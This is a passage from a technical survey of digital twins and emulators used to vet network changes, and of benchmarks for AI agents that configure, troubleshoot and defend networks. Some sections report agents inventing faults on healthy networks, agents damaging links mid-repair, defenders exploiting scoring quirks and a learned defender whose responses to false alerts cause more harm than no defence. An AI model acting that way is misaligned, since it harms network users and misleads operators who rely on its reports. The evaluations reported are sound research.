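OpenTwin rejects more actions when its twin is bad, which works only if the network can safely stay as it is. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026), the controller has to choose a transmit power for a cell when two xApps request different levels, one to save energy and the other to improve coverage.

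Their system uses a twin to predict which compromise would be best and keeps a running average of the twin's recent errors. When the average passes a threshold, the system stops following the twin and uses the best setting it has already tried on the live network. In simulations where the twin had a severe error of 10 decibels, this reduced the average shortfall against the best possible result from 11.19 to 0.55 on their scale, which combines throughput and energy use.

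Almohammedi and colleagues assume that the best setting changes slowly. If it does, a setting that worked earlier is a reasonable choice, but it could be a bad one after a sudden surge in demand. Their method also gives no guaranteed error rate. The gate could check the earlier setting before the controller returns to it.

### Commands acknowledged but never applied

All of this assumes that the base station carries out the commands it receives. Commands travel over E2, the standard interface between the controller and the base stations. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), the controller sends a control request and the base station returns an acknowledgement.

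Zhang and colleagues found that the acknowledgement can be false. In the release of OpenAirInterface they tested, every control function reported success without passing the command to the scheduler, the part of the base station that shares out radio capacity. An xApp would therefore have recorded a change that never happened. They also connected a base station running srsRAN, another open-source system, and its scheduler carried out the commands exactly. When an xApp asked for half of the station's 51 blocks of radio capacity, it got 25, which is half rounded down.

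The gate may not detect a false acknowledgement. When an xApp puts an empty cell to sleep, OpenTwin predicts that the measurements will stay the same. If the base station acknowledges the command but doesn't carry it out, they do stay the same, so the gate records a correct prediction and narrows its radius slightly. This only wastes some electricity. Failing to wake a cell is more serious, because the neighbouring cell may already be overloaded.

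Zhang and colleagues therefore confirm each action at the scheduler. An outside company that writes xApps may not have access to the scheduler and would have to infer from the reported measurements whether a command took effect. This is fairly easy for commands that should cause a visible change, such as a lower share of capacity for one group of users.

#### Seven defects

Connecting the second base-station system and the radio hardware to the same controller exposed seven defects. In each case, one program relied on an assumption about another that turned out to be false:

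| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| A certain optional field never appears in a message | Every xApp that listed the connected base stations crashed |
| Another optional field always appears | The controller crashed when an xApp subscribed to measurements, which disconnected all the base stations |
| The controller knows every function that a base station offers | It crashed instead of rejecting the unknown function |
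| A base station offers only the types of report it can produce | The xApp tried to run code that did not exist |
| A field has the same length in every version of the protocol | A request for an acknowledgement became a request for none, so the command took effect but the xApp never heard |
| A function's identifier also shows its version | The software read version 2 messages with a version 3 decoder, without checking |
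| A connected base station never disappears | The controller crashed when one did |

Five of the seven defects in the table can't occur when one supplier develops both the controller and the base stations, because both are built on the same assumptions. Several are also far more harmful than the actions the gate was built to check. A badly chosen sleep command affects one cell and its neighbours, but the second defect cut off every base station when an xApp only requested data.

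Other researchers have found similar problems. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) compares the E2 software in srsRAN with FlexRIC, which OpenAirInterface uses. If a controller tries to cancel a subscription that doesn't exist, FlexRIC reports success and srsRAN reports failure. Neither supports modifying a subscription, but srsRAN rejects the request while FlexRIC shuts down. In *Interoperability Assessment of Fronthaul and E2 Interfaces for Multi-Vendor Open RAN Systems* (2026), the base-station equipment passed the standard test for setting up an E2 connection but then reported the wrong cell identity. An xApp that relied on this identity could send a command to the wrong cell or attribute one cell's measurements to another.

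The last case is a particular problem for OpenTwin, because reported measurements are its main evidence of an action's effects. Its developers also found that the standard specifies how to encode a measurement but lets each manufacturer decide how to calculate it, so two compliant base stations can report different values for the same conditions.

OpenAirInterface and srsRAN are open-source systems, so the seven defects are weak evidence of how common such defects are in commercial equipment. The gate's formula could not have predicted any of them, since it calculates only what happens to traffic after a base station carries out a command. Finding them requires running each supplier's actual software together, as ByteDance does for routers, before any of it controls live cells.

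## AI agents that plan the tests, and emulated networks that test AI agents

A twin can expose a fault only if a test checks for it. ByteDance runs the same set of checks after every command, but many changes also need their own tests, which engineers usually write by hand. Aether, the system from Cisco and Swisscom, uses language models to write them instead. Other researchers use emulated networks to test how an AI agent behaves before anyone connects it to a live network.

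### From a stated purpose to a test plan

Aether divides the work among five agents. An assistant talks to the engineer and passes tasks to the other four. A query agent turns questions, such as which routers have a route to a given address, into searches of the twin's database. An impact agent reads the purpose of the change and lists the devices and services it could affect. A planner uses this list to write a test plan, and an executor runs the plan on the twin and reports the results. The agents don't write the change, and a person decides whether to deploy it.

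Aether's executor can use Batfish to check reachability, loops and filters, and ns-3 or RouteNet to predict delay and loss. It can also use a tool that searches the configurations for unusual lines. Auge and colleagues planned to add emulation but had not yet done it, so Aether checked every change by calculation or simulation.

They first tested Aether on eight synthetic scenarios, including a firewall update, a move to a new internet provider and a reorganisation of filter rules. Each scenario had one correct change and one faulty one, and the agents tested both repeatedly, with the request worded in four ways. They then tested it on two past incidents:

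| Test | Faulty changes blocked | Precision | Precision, main fault only | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight synthetic scenarios | 94% | 64% | 89% | 223 s |
| Incident 1: routing loop | 100% | 57% | 100% | 414 s |
| Incident 2: lost traffic | 100% | 90% | 100% | 395 s |

Precision is the share of blocked changes that were faulty. Half of the synthetic changes were faulty, so a gate that blocked every change would have a precision of 50%, and Aether's 64% is not much better. Out of 100 faulty and 100 correct changes, Aether would block 94 of the faulty ones and about 53 of the correct ones (94 / (94 + 53) ≈ 64%).

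Many of these false refusals came from side tests that needed data the twin didn't have. Counting only the test aimed at the main fault raises precision to 89%, but an operator can't use that figure to run a gate, because nobody knows in advance which test that will be.

Aether did worst on a fault in a backup path, where it blocked only 60% of the faulty changes. A backup path carries no traffic until the main path fails, so the plan has to include a test with the main path down to reveal the fault. Auge and colleagues don't report whether the plans lacked this test or the executor ran it wrongly. The executor's most common mistake was giving the tools the wrong parameters.

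All five agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was several generations old by late 2026. Smaller models had trouble using the tools. A newer model would probably write better plans and make fewer mistakes with the tools, but it couldn't supply data that the twin lacks.

### The two incidents

Auge and colleagues describe the operator in both incidents only as a major internet provider, but two of the researchers work at Swisscom. Outshift, Cisco's unit for new products, describes a major Swisscom outage that began with a small configuration error that conventional laboratory testing had missed. After four months of joint development, the agents reproduced the outage. For the published evaluation, the researchers rebuilt both incidents on a laboratory copy with 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of configuration.

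The first incident involved two groups of routers, each with its own instance of IS-IS, a protocol for exchanging routes inside one operator's network. Border routers copied routes from each group into the other. The faulty change made copied routes look native, which bypassed the protection against copying them back. For example, a route to a server in group A could enter group B and then return to A as if the server were in B. Routers in A might then send packets for the server to B, whose routers would send them back.

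The second incident happened while engineers were moving a route summary to a different router. A summary is one announcement that covers a block of addresses. The router that announces it also needs detailed routes to the addresses inside the block. The new router announced the same summary as the old one but lacked the detailed routes for some of the traffic it attracted. The core routers had two equally good paths and split the traffic between them, and the half that went to the new router was lost.

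An ordinary connectivity test would pass half the time, whenever its packets went to the old router. Repeating it might not help, because routers with several equal paths usually send identical packets down the same one. Ten tests with different headers would be much better, since they would all pass only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. Aether's plans checked the routes directly, including whether the summary was present and whether certain detailed routes were absent.

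Both tests benefited from hindsight. Experts used the incident reviews to decide what a good plan should contain. The developers had also extended Batfish to handle several features it lacked, including the two at fault, route copying within IS-IS and route summaries. Without these extensions, even a perfect plan might have found nothing. The results show that Aether can catch a known kind of fault once its tools can represent it, but they are weaker evidence that it can catch unfamiliar ones.

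Precision was also low for the routing loop, at 57%. If half of the changes in that test were correct, as in the synthetic scenarios, Aether blocked about three quarters of the correct ones.

### What a plan can leave out

On average, the plans met 91.7% of the experts' requirements for the routing loop and 95.6% for the lost traffic. Some omissions were important. A quarter of the plans for the loop had no end-to-end connectivity test, and 11% of the plans for the lost traffic didn't check that certain routes were absent. Aether still blocked every faulty change, because other tests in the plan overlapped with the missing ones. But the gate would approve a faulty change if the plan left out the only test that could reveal the fault.

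Every required test appeared in at least one run, so an operator could have the planner write several plans and combine them. If each plan has an independent 25% chance of omitting the connectivity test, three plans would all omit it in 0.25³ = 1.6% of cases. But the extra tests would cause more false refusals, and combining plans can't add a test that the model always omits.

Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. The planner relies on the impact agent's assessment, which sometimes leaves out information. The person making the final decision gets a detailed report on the tests that ran, but a missing test is easy to overlook in a long list of passed tests.

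A mistake in the request is even harder to catch. Suppose an engineer asks for the removal of a branch office link that seems unused but is the office's backup. The program that writes the change removes the link. The planner works from the same request, so it tests only that the link is gone and that the office can still reach headquarters. Both tests pass, and the office loses its connection the next time its main link fails. Using a different model for the planner might not help, because both programs would still work from the mistaken request. A standing rule that every office must stay connected if any one link fails would catch the mistake, provided the gate applies the rule to every change, regardless of what the test plan includes.

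### Exams for agents that configure and repair networks

An admission gate tests one action, while an exam measures an agent's performance over many tasks. A good score can help an operator decide which agents may propose changes, but it doesn't show that the next change is safe. The exams differ in whether they count harm an agent does before reaching a correct result.

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) most directly measures the damage agents do while repairing a network. The benchmark, formerly called NetPress, generates new tasks at random so that agents can't have memorised the answers. In one type of task, the agent has to repair broken links or forwarding rules in an emulated network. The benchmark checks the network after every step as well as at the end, so an agent that disables a healthy link and restores it before finishing can be rated correct but unsafe. Some agents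 avoided damage but didn't fix the fault in an acceptable time.

The agents, which ran on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, gave a correct result in 24% of tasks on average, and the best scored below 60%. These scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the finding that small test sets are unreliable still applies. With fewer than 200 tasks, the average was 38% instead of 24%, and the agents' uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. With thousands of tasks, the ranges no longer overlapped. An operator comparing agents on a few dozen tasks could easily choose the wrong one.

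NetArena's networks are simple. Its routing tasks use a single router and ordinary Linux commands, as *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out. NetConfArena runs manufacturers' router software in an emulator, and its tasks require coordinated changes to several devices. The agent can read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics and wait for routes to settle. Once it submits its work, hidden tests check how the network behaves, so any commands that achieve the purpose can pass.

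Liu and colleagues collected 3,840 runs on 480 tasks. Agents with the strongest models solved many of the tasks, but their reliability varied by setting. Weaker models often failed because they ignored details in the instructions, planned badly or gave up after an unexpected response, rather than because they knew too little about router commands. The benchmark records every step, but the hidden tests run only at the end, so an outage that the agent caused and then repaired would not lower its test score.

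Checking only the finished configuration has the same gap. *NetAgentBench* (2026) points out that a solver can guarantee that a configuration is safe but can't evaluate the decisions an agent made while producing it. If the agent works directly on a live network, each intermediate state would affect real users. An agent that works on a copy and submits only the finished change avoids most of this risk, though the order in which the commands run still matters.

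#### Finding the fault

A repair agent first has to find out what is wrong. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, present NIKA, a collection of 640 incidents in emulated networks. They tested three models on a subset of 150:

| Model | Detected a fault | Located it | Identified the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
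| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 68.7% | 55.3% |

Fault detection stayed about as good when the networks grew from an average of 11 devices to 101, but locating the fault and finding its cause became harder. GPT-5 also tended to give vague explanations, such as temporary congestion, even when counters showed corrupted packets or overflowing queues. If it could act on such a diagnosis, it might reroute traffic when the real problem was a damaged cable.

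NIKA measures delay and packet loss while the agent investigates, because diagnostic tools can disturb traffic. It doesn't yet evaluate repairs. Wang and colleagues plan to have agents check their proposed repairs in Batfish before applying them.

#### Faults that don't exist

Every incident in NIKA contains a real fault, so it can't be used to test whether an agent would leave a healthy network alone. *FaulT-Bench* covers this case with 200 scenarios. In 72 of them, the network is healthy but a user reports a problem that doesn't exist. The researchers tested Claude Code, SADE (an agent that uses the same Claude model with added troubleshooting guides), and a simpler GPT-5 agent.

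All three were good at finding real faults, even when the report blamed the wrong device. On healthy networks, they usually disproved the user's complaint but sometimes kept searching until they found something unusual and harmless to blame. The wording of the report had a large effect on how often this happened:

| Report about a healthy network | SADE | Claude Code | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
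| Technical, with a suspected cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Vague and uncertain | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Suspected cause, but no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

The percentages are the share of completed diagnoses that reported a fault. Claude Code also ran out of time without an answer in 49% of the runs in the last row. Unlike a claim that a certain gateway keeps failing, a vague complaint contains nothing specific for an agent to check and refute.

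On the technical reports, SADE raised false alarms more than twice as often as Claude Code, and its troubleshooting guides may have contributed. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time if the agent only writes diagnoses, but an agent that can also make repairs would change a healthy network. A gate might approve the unnecessary change because it can look harmless on a twin.

The benchmark has a language model grade the proposed repairs as text and doesn't run them. For accurately reported faults, the repairs scored 0.95 out of 1 on average, which shows that they were close to the expected solution but not that they would have worked on the network.

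### Defending an emulated company network

Experiments on computer security show how much a written check can miss. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to defend emulated company networks that ran real firewall and router software. One agent proposed a defence against a recorded attack, a second turned it into device commands and a third reviewed the commands. The system then repeated the attack on the changed network. A defence counted as successful if fewer of the attack's steps worked and the compromised computer could still reach another internal machine and a website.

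The full team succeeded in 46.7% of attempts. The rate was 38.6% without revisions based on the reviewer's comments, and 10.7% when a single agent using the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, did all three jobs. The reviewer could find mistakes in the text of a rule, but only repeating the attack could reliably show whether the rule was in the right place, for instance on a firewall that the attacker's traffic crossed.

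The test for harm is much weaker than the test for effectiveness. Two successful connections from one computer are little evidence that the network still works for everyone else, so a rule that cut the accounting department off from its files could still count as a success. Any reduction in the attack's progress, however small, also counts as a success. The attacker follows a fixed script, so the experiment can't show whether a human attacker would find a way around the new rule.

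#### The CAGE challenges

Most research on automated cyber defence uses simulators instead. The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, public competitions built on the CybORG simulator. CybORG can also connect to an emulated network, but Frydman and colleagues note that the competitions use only the simulation. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), the defenders must remove attackers while keeping services available to users. Most entries have been agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

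*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examines how the fourth challenge is scored. Each defender controls several agents, and an action such as restoring a computer from a clean copy takes several steps. If a defender sends an agent a new command before the last one finishes, the simulator discards the new command without an error message, but still subtracts a point if that command was to restore a computer.

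The two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, avoid this penalty by checking whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check in H-MARL, its score fell by 146 points, which more than doubled its total loss. The actions that ran in the simulated network were exactly the same as before, so the drop came from commands that never took effect.

Chance can also decide the ranking. Two tests of the same version of KEEP on the same 100 episodes could produce scores up to 14.9 points apart, because the defender chooses its actions partly at random. First and second place on the competition's leaderboard were separated by 4.65 points. Scores also depend heavily on the attacker. When Rice and colleagues made the attacker concentrate on causing damage, both defenders lost about six times as many points.

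The simulator for an earlier challenge, CAGE 2, had more basic faults. *CybORG++* (2024) lists defensive actions that didn't work as intended, attacks that didn't reliably affect the score, and attacks that the defender couldn't see. Agents trained in the simulator may have learned to exploit or work around these bugs. Before using a simulator's score as evidence, an operator would have to check that it carries out and scores actions correctly.

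### From a simulator to an emulated network

Many reinforcement-learning agents take too long to train directly on an emulated network because they may need millions of steps. Researchers therefore train them in a simulator and then move them to a more realistic network. Performance often drops after the move because the training environment differs from the real one, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap.

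*NASimEmu* (2023) trained an attacking agent in a simulator and then moved it to an emulated network of ten machines. The agent navigated the network and broke into machines behind a firewall, although some actions failed because connections were unreliable. This was a single demonstration, and the paper did not measure a success rate.

*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes another approach, CyGIL, which automatically generates a simulator from the emulated network. The simulator is meant to give the agent the same actions and observations in training that it will have later. Researchers can then train the agent in the fast simulator and test it in the slower emulated network.

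An emulated network needs simulated users as well as copies of the machines, because a defender has to tell attacks from ordinary work. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. For example, an agent that shuts down every suspicious computer would do well in a simulator where every alert comes from an attack.

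*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on an emulated network of 37 machines. For two hours, simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and logged in remotely while an automated attacker tried to take over machines. The defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. At each step, it received a penalty for every compromised machine and every machine it had made unavailable.

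The researchers trained one agent in a simulator with perfect alerts and another in a simulator where 1% of alerts were false and 1% were missing. They compared both with a fixed rule that responds to every alert, with no defence at all, and with five people who had experience in analysing logs. The table gives the average total costs with simulated employees present, so lower is better:

| Defender | Attacker focused on one target | Attacker exploring widely |
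|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with imperfect alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The agent trained with perfect alerts did worse against both attackers than no defence did. Against the focused attacker, it reduced the cost of the attack from 2,883 to 1,435, but its own actions cost 11,770. Ordinary work by the simulated employees roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7% to 3.3% per step for each type of attack activity, and the agent kept responding to these false alerts.

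Training with imperfect alerts cut the agent's total cost against the focused attacker by 56%, even though the simulator had fewer false alerts than the emulated network. The agent trained this way did better than no defence against the exploring attacker. Against the focused attacker, it reduced attack costs by 1,228 but added 4,157 in defence costs, so attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the agent to be worth using. Whether it is worth using therefore depends as much on how the costs are set as on the agent's skill.

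The human results come from only three people facing the focused attacker and two facing the exploring one. The people facing the exploring attacker limited its damage about as well as the agent trained with perfect alerts did. Those facing the focused attacker did worse than the agent, with attack costs of 2,141 to its 1,435. But both groups were much better than the agent at ignoring false alerts. Against the exploring attacker, people's defensive actions cost 1,069 on average, compared with the agent's 12,456.

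## Where twins and emulators depart from the real network

ByteDance's emulator, Crescent, runs the manufacturers' own router software but still misses some incidents. Gao and colleagues attribute the misses to uneven traffic, congestion, delay, hardware faults and faulty management software. Incidents at ByteDance that were not caused by changes to the network had causes such as traffic bursts, lost capacity and failed devices. These conditions also matter for an admission gate, because a change that is safe on a healthy network may be unsafe on one with a failing link.

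### Traffic that splits unevenly

Switches choose among equally good links by hashing packet headers. In one incident that Crescent missed, traffic went through this hashing at least twice and ended up badly unbalanced.

Suppose switch A applies a formula to each packet, sending packets with an even result to switch B and packets with an odd result to switch C. B uses the same formula to choose between two links of its own. Every packet that reaches B has an even result, so B sends them all down its first link. If B receives 80 gigabits per second and each of its links can carry 60, B drops 20 gigabits per second while its second link is unused.

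An engineer could cause this by replacing B with the same model of switch as A. The change would pass most tests on an emulated network, because both links work, the forwarding table lists both, and test packets arrive. A load calculation that assumes an even split would not reveal the problem either, because it would show 40 gigabits per second on each link. Tencent's emulated switch, which copies the real chip's formula, could reproduce the problem if engineers gave it realistic packet headers.

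Congestion and delay are harder to copy. Virtual routers are too slow to carry real loads, and a twin that represents traffic as numbers, as MirrorNet does, leaves out the time packets spend in queues. *Virne* (2025), a simulator for training controllers that assign shared computing and network capacity, replaces queueing delay and jitter (variation in delay) with statistical values for each link. By default it also assumes that the controller has complete information about the network and that every server delivers exactly its stated capacity. Real servers slow down when other programs on them are busy, so a controller could fill a server to its limit in the simulator without any slowdown appearing. Users of Virne can add random variation or hide some of the measurements, but they have to know roughly how much to add or hide.

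### Traffic that reacts to the network

Phones and servers adjust their sending rate to the capacity they get, so traffic recorded before a change may differ from traffic after it. *CellTwin* (Wan, Xie and Jamieson, 2026) measured this effect on T-Mobile's live 5G network.

CellReplay is an emulator that records a cell's capacity and replays it to other programs. While recording, it sends data as fast as it can. The base station's scheduler responds to the long queue by giving that user extra capacity, so the recording includes capacity that a more cautious program would not have received. In tests, Copa, which sets its sending rate to keep queues short, reached only 15 megabits per second on the live network, where one user could get up to 270. In the emulator it reached about four times its live speed.

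In another test, a video player shared the cell with a large data transfer. In the emulator, the player got about half the capacity and streamed in 4K. On the live network, the scheduler gave most of the capacity to the transfer, which always had data waiting, and the player streamed at a much lower quality.

A twin that replays recorded traffic could mislead an admission gate, because the recording does not respond to the controller's action. Suppose a controller wants to move 20 people watching video from a crowded cell, where each uses 5 megabits per second, to an empty neighbour that can carry 250. The twin predicts a total of 100 megabits per second, a load of 40%, and the gate approves the move. In the live network, the video players detect the spare capacity and try to stream at 15 megabits per second each, or 300 in total, which is more than the new cell can carry.

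A full simulation keeps this feedback, but its developers have to guess how the scheduler works because manufacturers keep their scheduling methods secret. When Wan and colleagues gave the ns-3 simulator the same radio settings as T-Mobile's network, the simulated throughput was well below the real network's.

The researchers' own emulator, CellTwin, learns the scheduler's behaviour from measurements. It was trained on 237 two-minute sessions, about eight hours in all, with up to four phones under the researchers' control. They defined an emulator's error as the distance between its distribution of results and the live one, as a percentage of the live average. For the bit rate of video calls, CellTwin's error was 23%, compared with more than 55% for CellReplay and an older replay tool. With two to four phones competing, CellTwin's average error was 10% to 22% for throughput and 20% to 27%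 for delay.

That is a large improvement, but a gate would still need a wide safety margin. Training took a week on four GPUs, and an operator would have to repeat it whenever the manufacturer changed the scheduler.

### Hardware and the software around it

A virtual link stays up until someone takes it down. Some real links flap, meaning they repeatedly fail and recover. If a snapshot is taken while a flapping link is up, the copy contains a healthy link, and the gate may approve moving traffic onto it.

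Gao and colleagues also mention a rarer fault, in which the optical equipment beneath the routers loses capacity and packets are dropped. Suppose a link has a nominal capacity of 400 gigabits per second but the optical equipment can carry only 300. A change that raises the load from 250 to 350 would look safe on the twin, where the link would be at 88% of capacity, but the live network would drop 50 gigabits per second. The twin can't reveal such a fault, but once engineers have noticed it by other means, they can lower the link's capacity in the twin.

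Faults in the forwarding chip are even harder to reproduce. A router's software can hold a correct route that its chip has failed to store, so the routing table looks right while packets go missing. An emulated router has no such chip and would deliver the packets.

Virtual devices also have faults that the real ones lack. When ByteDance's engineers gave one manufacturer's container a large number of ports, the process that identifies neighbouring devices kept crashing. Routing still worked, so nobody noticed until the crash logs had used up the server's memory. A gate that treated such a failure as an effect of the change under test would reject a safe change.

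Software that manages the network from outside can also cause incidents that testing misses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning controller for Netconf, a protocol for changing device settings. Crescent applies a procedure's commands itself, so it doesn't test the program that will send them to the live network. If that program lost its connection halfway through installing a filter, just before the line that lets engineers log in, the live router would have only half of the filter the gate approved, and engineers could be locked out.

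Microsoft's engineers caught bugs of this kind by running their real migration scripts on the copy. Even with real scripts, though, a test can't reveal that a real base station acknowledges commands without carrying them out if the simulated station carries out every command.

### Between one stable state and the next

After each command, Crescent waits for routes to settle before it runs its checks, so it misses faults that appear and disappear while routers are still reacting.

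Suppose routers A and B share a link, and each also has its own link to a data centre. At present A sends data-centre traffic through B. An engineer wants to free B's data-centre link for maintenance, so the change tells A to use its own link and B to send its traffic through A. There are four combinations of old and new routes:

| Router A | Router B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old: through B | Old: own link | Packets arrive |
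| New: own link | Old: own link | Packets arrive |
| Old: through B | New: through A | Packets loop between A and B |
| New: own link | New: through A | Packets arrive |

The network works before and after the change, so comparing those two states reveals no problem. The change is harmless if A updates first, but if B updates first, B sends packets to A, which sends them straight back.

The loop can also harm traffic unrelated to the data centre. Each packet carries a hop limit that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the limit reaches zero. A packet with 60 hops left crosses the link between A and B 60 times, 30 in each direction. One gigabit per second of looping traffic can therefore grow to 30 gigabits per second each way, enough to overload a 10-gigabit link. If each crossing takes a millisecond, the traffic reaches that level in 60 milliseconds, and the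 loop has gone by the time anyone compares the routes again.

Packets can be lost even without a loop. Suppose two links can each carry 100 gigabits per second, and each has one tunnel carrying 60. A traffic-engineering controller swaps the tunnels. Both links are at 60% before and after the swap, but if one tunnel moves first, one link briefly receives 120. The controller can keep each link at or below 90 by moving half of the first tunnel's traffic, then all of the second's, then the rest of the first's.

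A gate could check the intermediate states by calculation, but if n routers each switch once, in any order, there are 2ⁿ combinations of old and new routes. That is 1,024 combinations for ten routers and more than a billion for 30. Enforcing a safe order is usually easier, for example by updating A and confirming its new route before updating B.

Emulated routers pass through intermediate states, but not necessarily at the same speed or in the same order as real ones. Gao and colleagues found that the same emulated network settled faster when they scattered its devices randomly across servers than when they kept neighbouring devices together. Most route updates stay within one data centre, so grouping its devices on one server made the updates wait for that server's processor. The timing depended partly on the servers, which the live network doesn't have. A test run without a loop is therefore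 weak evidence that the live change will not cause one.

### Radio signals

The strength of a radio signal depends on what surrounds the antenna, so a radio twin also needs a model of the surroundings. Ray tracing uses a three-dimensional model of the place to calculate the paths that radio waves take from antenna to phone, including reflections. The model has to include the shape and material of each surface.

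Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, isolated the errors from this step. They measured the real signal paths at 20 positions in a small laboratory and calculated the same paths with the ray tracer Sionna RT. They loaded each set of paths into a channel emulator placed between a real 5G base station and a modem. The emulator distorts a signal as the surroundings would. Only the paths differed between the two runs, so any difference in signal quality came from the calculated paths.

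The errors were high around the furniture. Rauf and colleagues attribute this mainly to incorrect materials in the model, which represented thin plywood cupboards as ordinary wood, plastic cable casing as plasterboard, and a table with metal legs as wood. An operator could measure the materials more carefully, but would still have to update the model whenever the furniture moved.

There was also a high error at one position very close to the transmitter. Sionna RT uses an antenna pattern that is accurate only at a distance, which a standard formula puts at

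R = 2D²/λ

where D is the width of the antenna and λ is the wavelength. For the 12.4-centimetre antenna in the laboratory, R is 34 centimetres, which hardly matters to a phone user. But R grows with the square of the width. At the same frequency, an antenna panel one metre wide would need about 22 metres, and phones on a street could easily be closer than that. Rauf and colleagues present the errors as maps without an overall average, so their results show where to expect errors but not how large a safety margin to use.

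#### Colosseum and a real office

*Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (Villa, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues, 2023) compared a whole emulated radio network with a real one. Colosseum, the emulated network, connects 128 radio nodes through hardware that imitates the signal paths between them. The real network, Arena, has 64 antennas on an office ceiling. Calculating the office's signal paths and installing them in Colosseum took about 36 hours.

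The researchers ran one base station and three phones, one of them moving, at the same positions in both networks. They averaged at least five runs and compared the results using normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 when two curves rise and fall together exactly. The correlation averaged 0.987 for throughput and 0.982 for signal quality across these tests and a set of Wi-Fi jamming tests.

These scores look excellent, but the measure ignores an error that matters to a gate. Leaving out shifts in time, the formula is

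ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are the real and emulated values, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. If the emulated value is always exactly 5 decibels too high, then y − ȳ equals x − x̄ and the score is a perfect 1. This nearly happened. One phone's signal quality differed from its emulated counterpart's by about 5 decibels throughout, a factor of three in power, and the score was 0.994.

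Suppose a gate requires at least 10 decibels and the twin predicts 12. If that prediction is 5 decibels too high, the phone gets only 7 and the gate wrongly approves the action. Villa and colleagues point out that an operator can correct a constant difference by adjusting the signal strength in the twin, but the operator must first measure that difference, which a correlation score doesn't show.

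The researchers offered each phone 5 megabits per second, and the two stationary phones received about that much in both networks. Similar throughput at such a light load doesn't show that the links had the same capacity.

#### From a twin to real phones

In *MIRAGE*, Saeizadeh, Feraudo and colleagues (2026) used a twin to choose settings for a real network. They placed two Samsung phones on one floor of a university building, one in clear view of the base station and one behind a conference room. The twin ran the same base-station software as the real network, but with ray-traced signals and software phones. Each phone was meant to receive 50 megabits per second.

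For the phone in view, the twin's throughput was within 1.5% of the real value. Both values were close to the offered load of 50, so they are weak evidence of the link's capacity. For the hidden phone, the twin's throughput was 36.5% too low.

Whether an error in this direction is dangerous depends on the operator's limit. Here, the controller had to keep the hidden phone's throughput below 10 megabits per second by restricting its share of radio capacity. If the error stayed the same, a setting that produced 10 in the twin would produce

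10 / (1 − 0.365) ≈ 15.7

on the real network, so approving it would be a mistake. If the operator had instead required a minimum speed, the same error would have led to false refusals.

For the phone in view, the controller tried 16 settings in the twin before it found one that met the cap, and that setting also worked on the real network. For the hidden phone, it had to change the real network four times, reducing the phone's maximum share to 65%, 35%, 25% and then 20%. Both phones ended up below their caps. However, the controller resumed its search only when throughput in the twin exceeded the cap, so it would not have corrected a violation that occurred only on the real network. The trial shows how a twin's error can reach the live network, but one run for each of two phones is too few to estimate how often this happens.

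The emulator was also unreliable under load. With eight software phones sending and receiving at once, only two of five starts met the researchers' criteria for delivering traffic. When four emulated cells shared one graphics processor, no run met all the timing criteria.

A twin that matches the real network in one configuration may not match it in others. *A Ray-Traced Digital Twin for 5G NR Positioning with OpenAirInterface* (2026) tests a system that locates phones by their signals. In a twin of the real test site, 90% of the errors were below 1.80 metres, compared with one to two metres on the physical network. With a narrower radio band, the twin's figure rose as high as 5.39 metres. The match in the first configuration may also be partly luck, because the twin had the advantage of perfectly synchronised clocks but did not combine repeated measurements as the physical system did.

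*ACHEM* (2026) extends such comparisons outdoors, with a drone that follows the same route in both networks and switches between cells. Its twin models only the direct signal and one ground reflection, which is reasonable over open land but would miss the reflections between buildings on a city street.

### Learned controllers outside the emulator

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) measures the sim-to-real gap by how much performance a controller loses when it moves to the physical network. Strictly, the comparison should be with the best possible controller for that network. Since nobody knows what that is, researchers use the strongest alternative they can run there.

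Two older projects made such comparisons on the Internet and came to different conclusions about emulators. *Pantheon* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is a shared platform for testing congestion control, the method by which a sender sets its rate. Over more than a year of measurements, the ranking of methods varied dramatically with the path the data took. *Pantheon* also produces emulators calibrated to real Internet paths, and reports that their results closely approximate those on the Internet. Researchers used the platform to develop neural-network controllers that also performed well on the Internet.

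The other project, Puffer, is a video-streaming service. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a blinded trial on Puffer that randomly assigned viewing sessions to different controllers and covered 38.6 years of video and 63,508 users. Learned and other sophisticated controllers had done well in emulators and simulators, but in the trial they struggled to beat a simple rule based on how much video the player had buffered.

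One reason was that network and user behaviour is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme cases have a large effect on the average. A short test will probably include none of these cases, which is also why the trial had to be so large.

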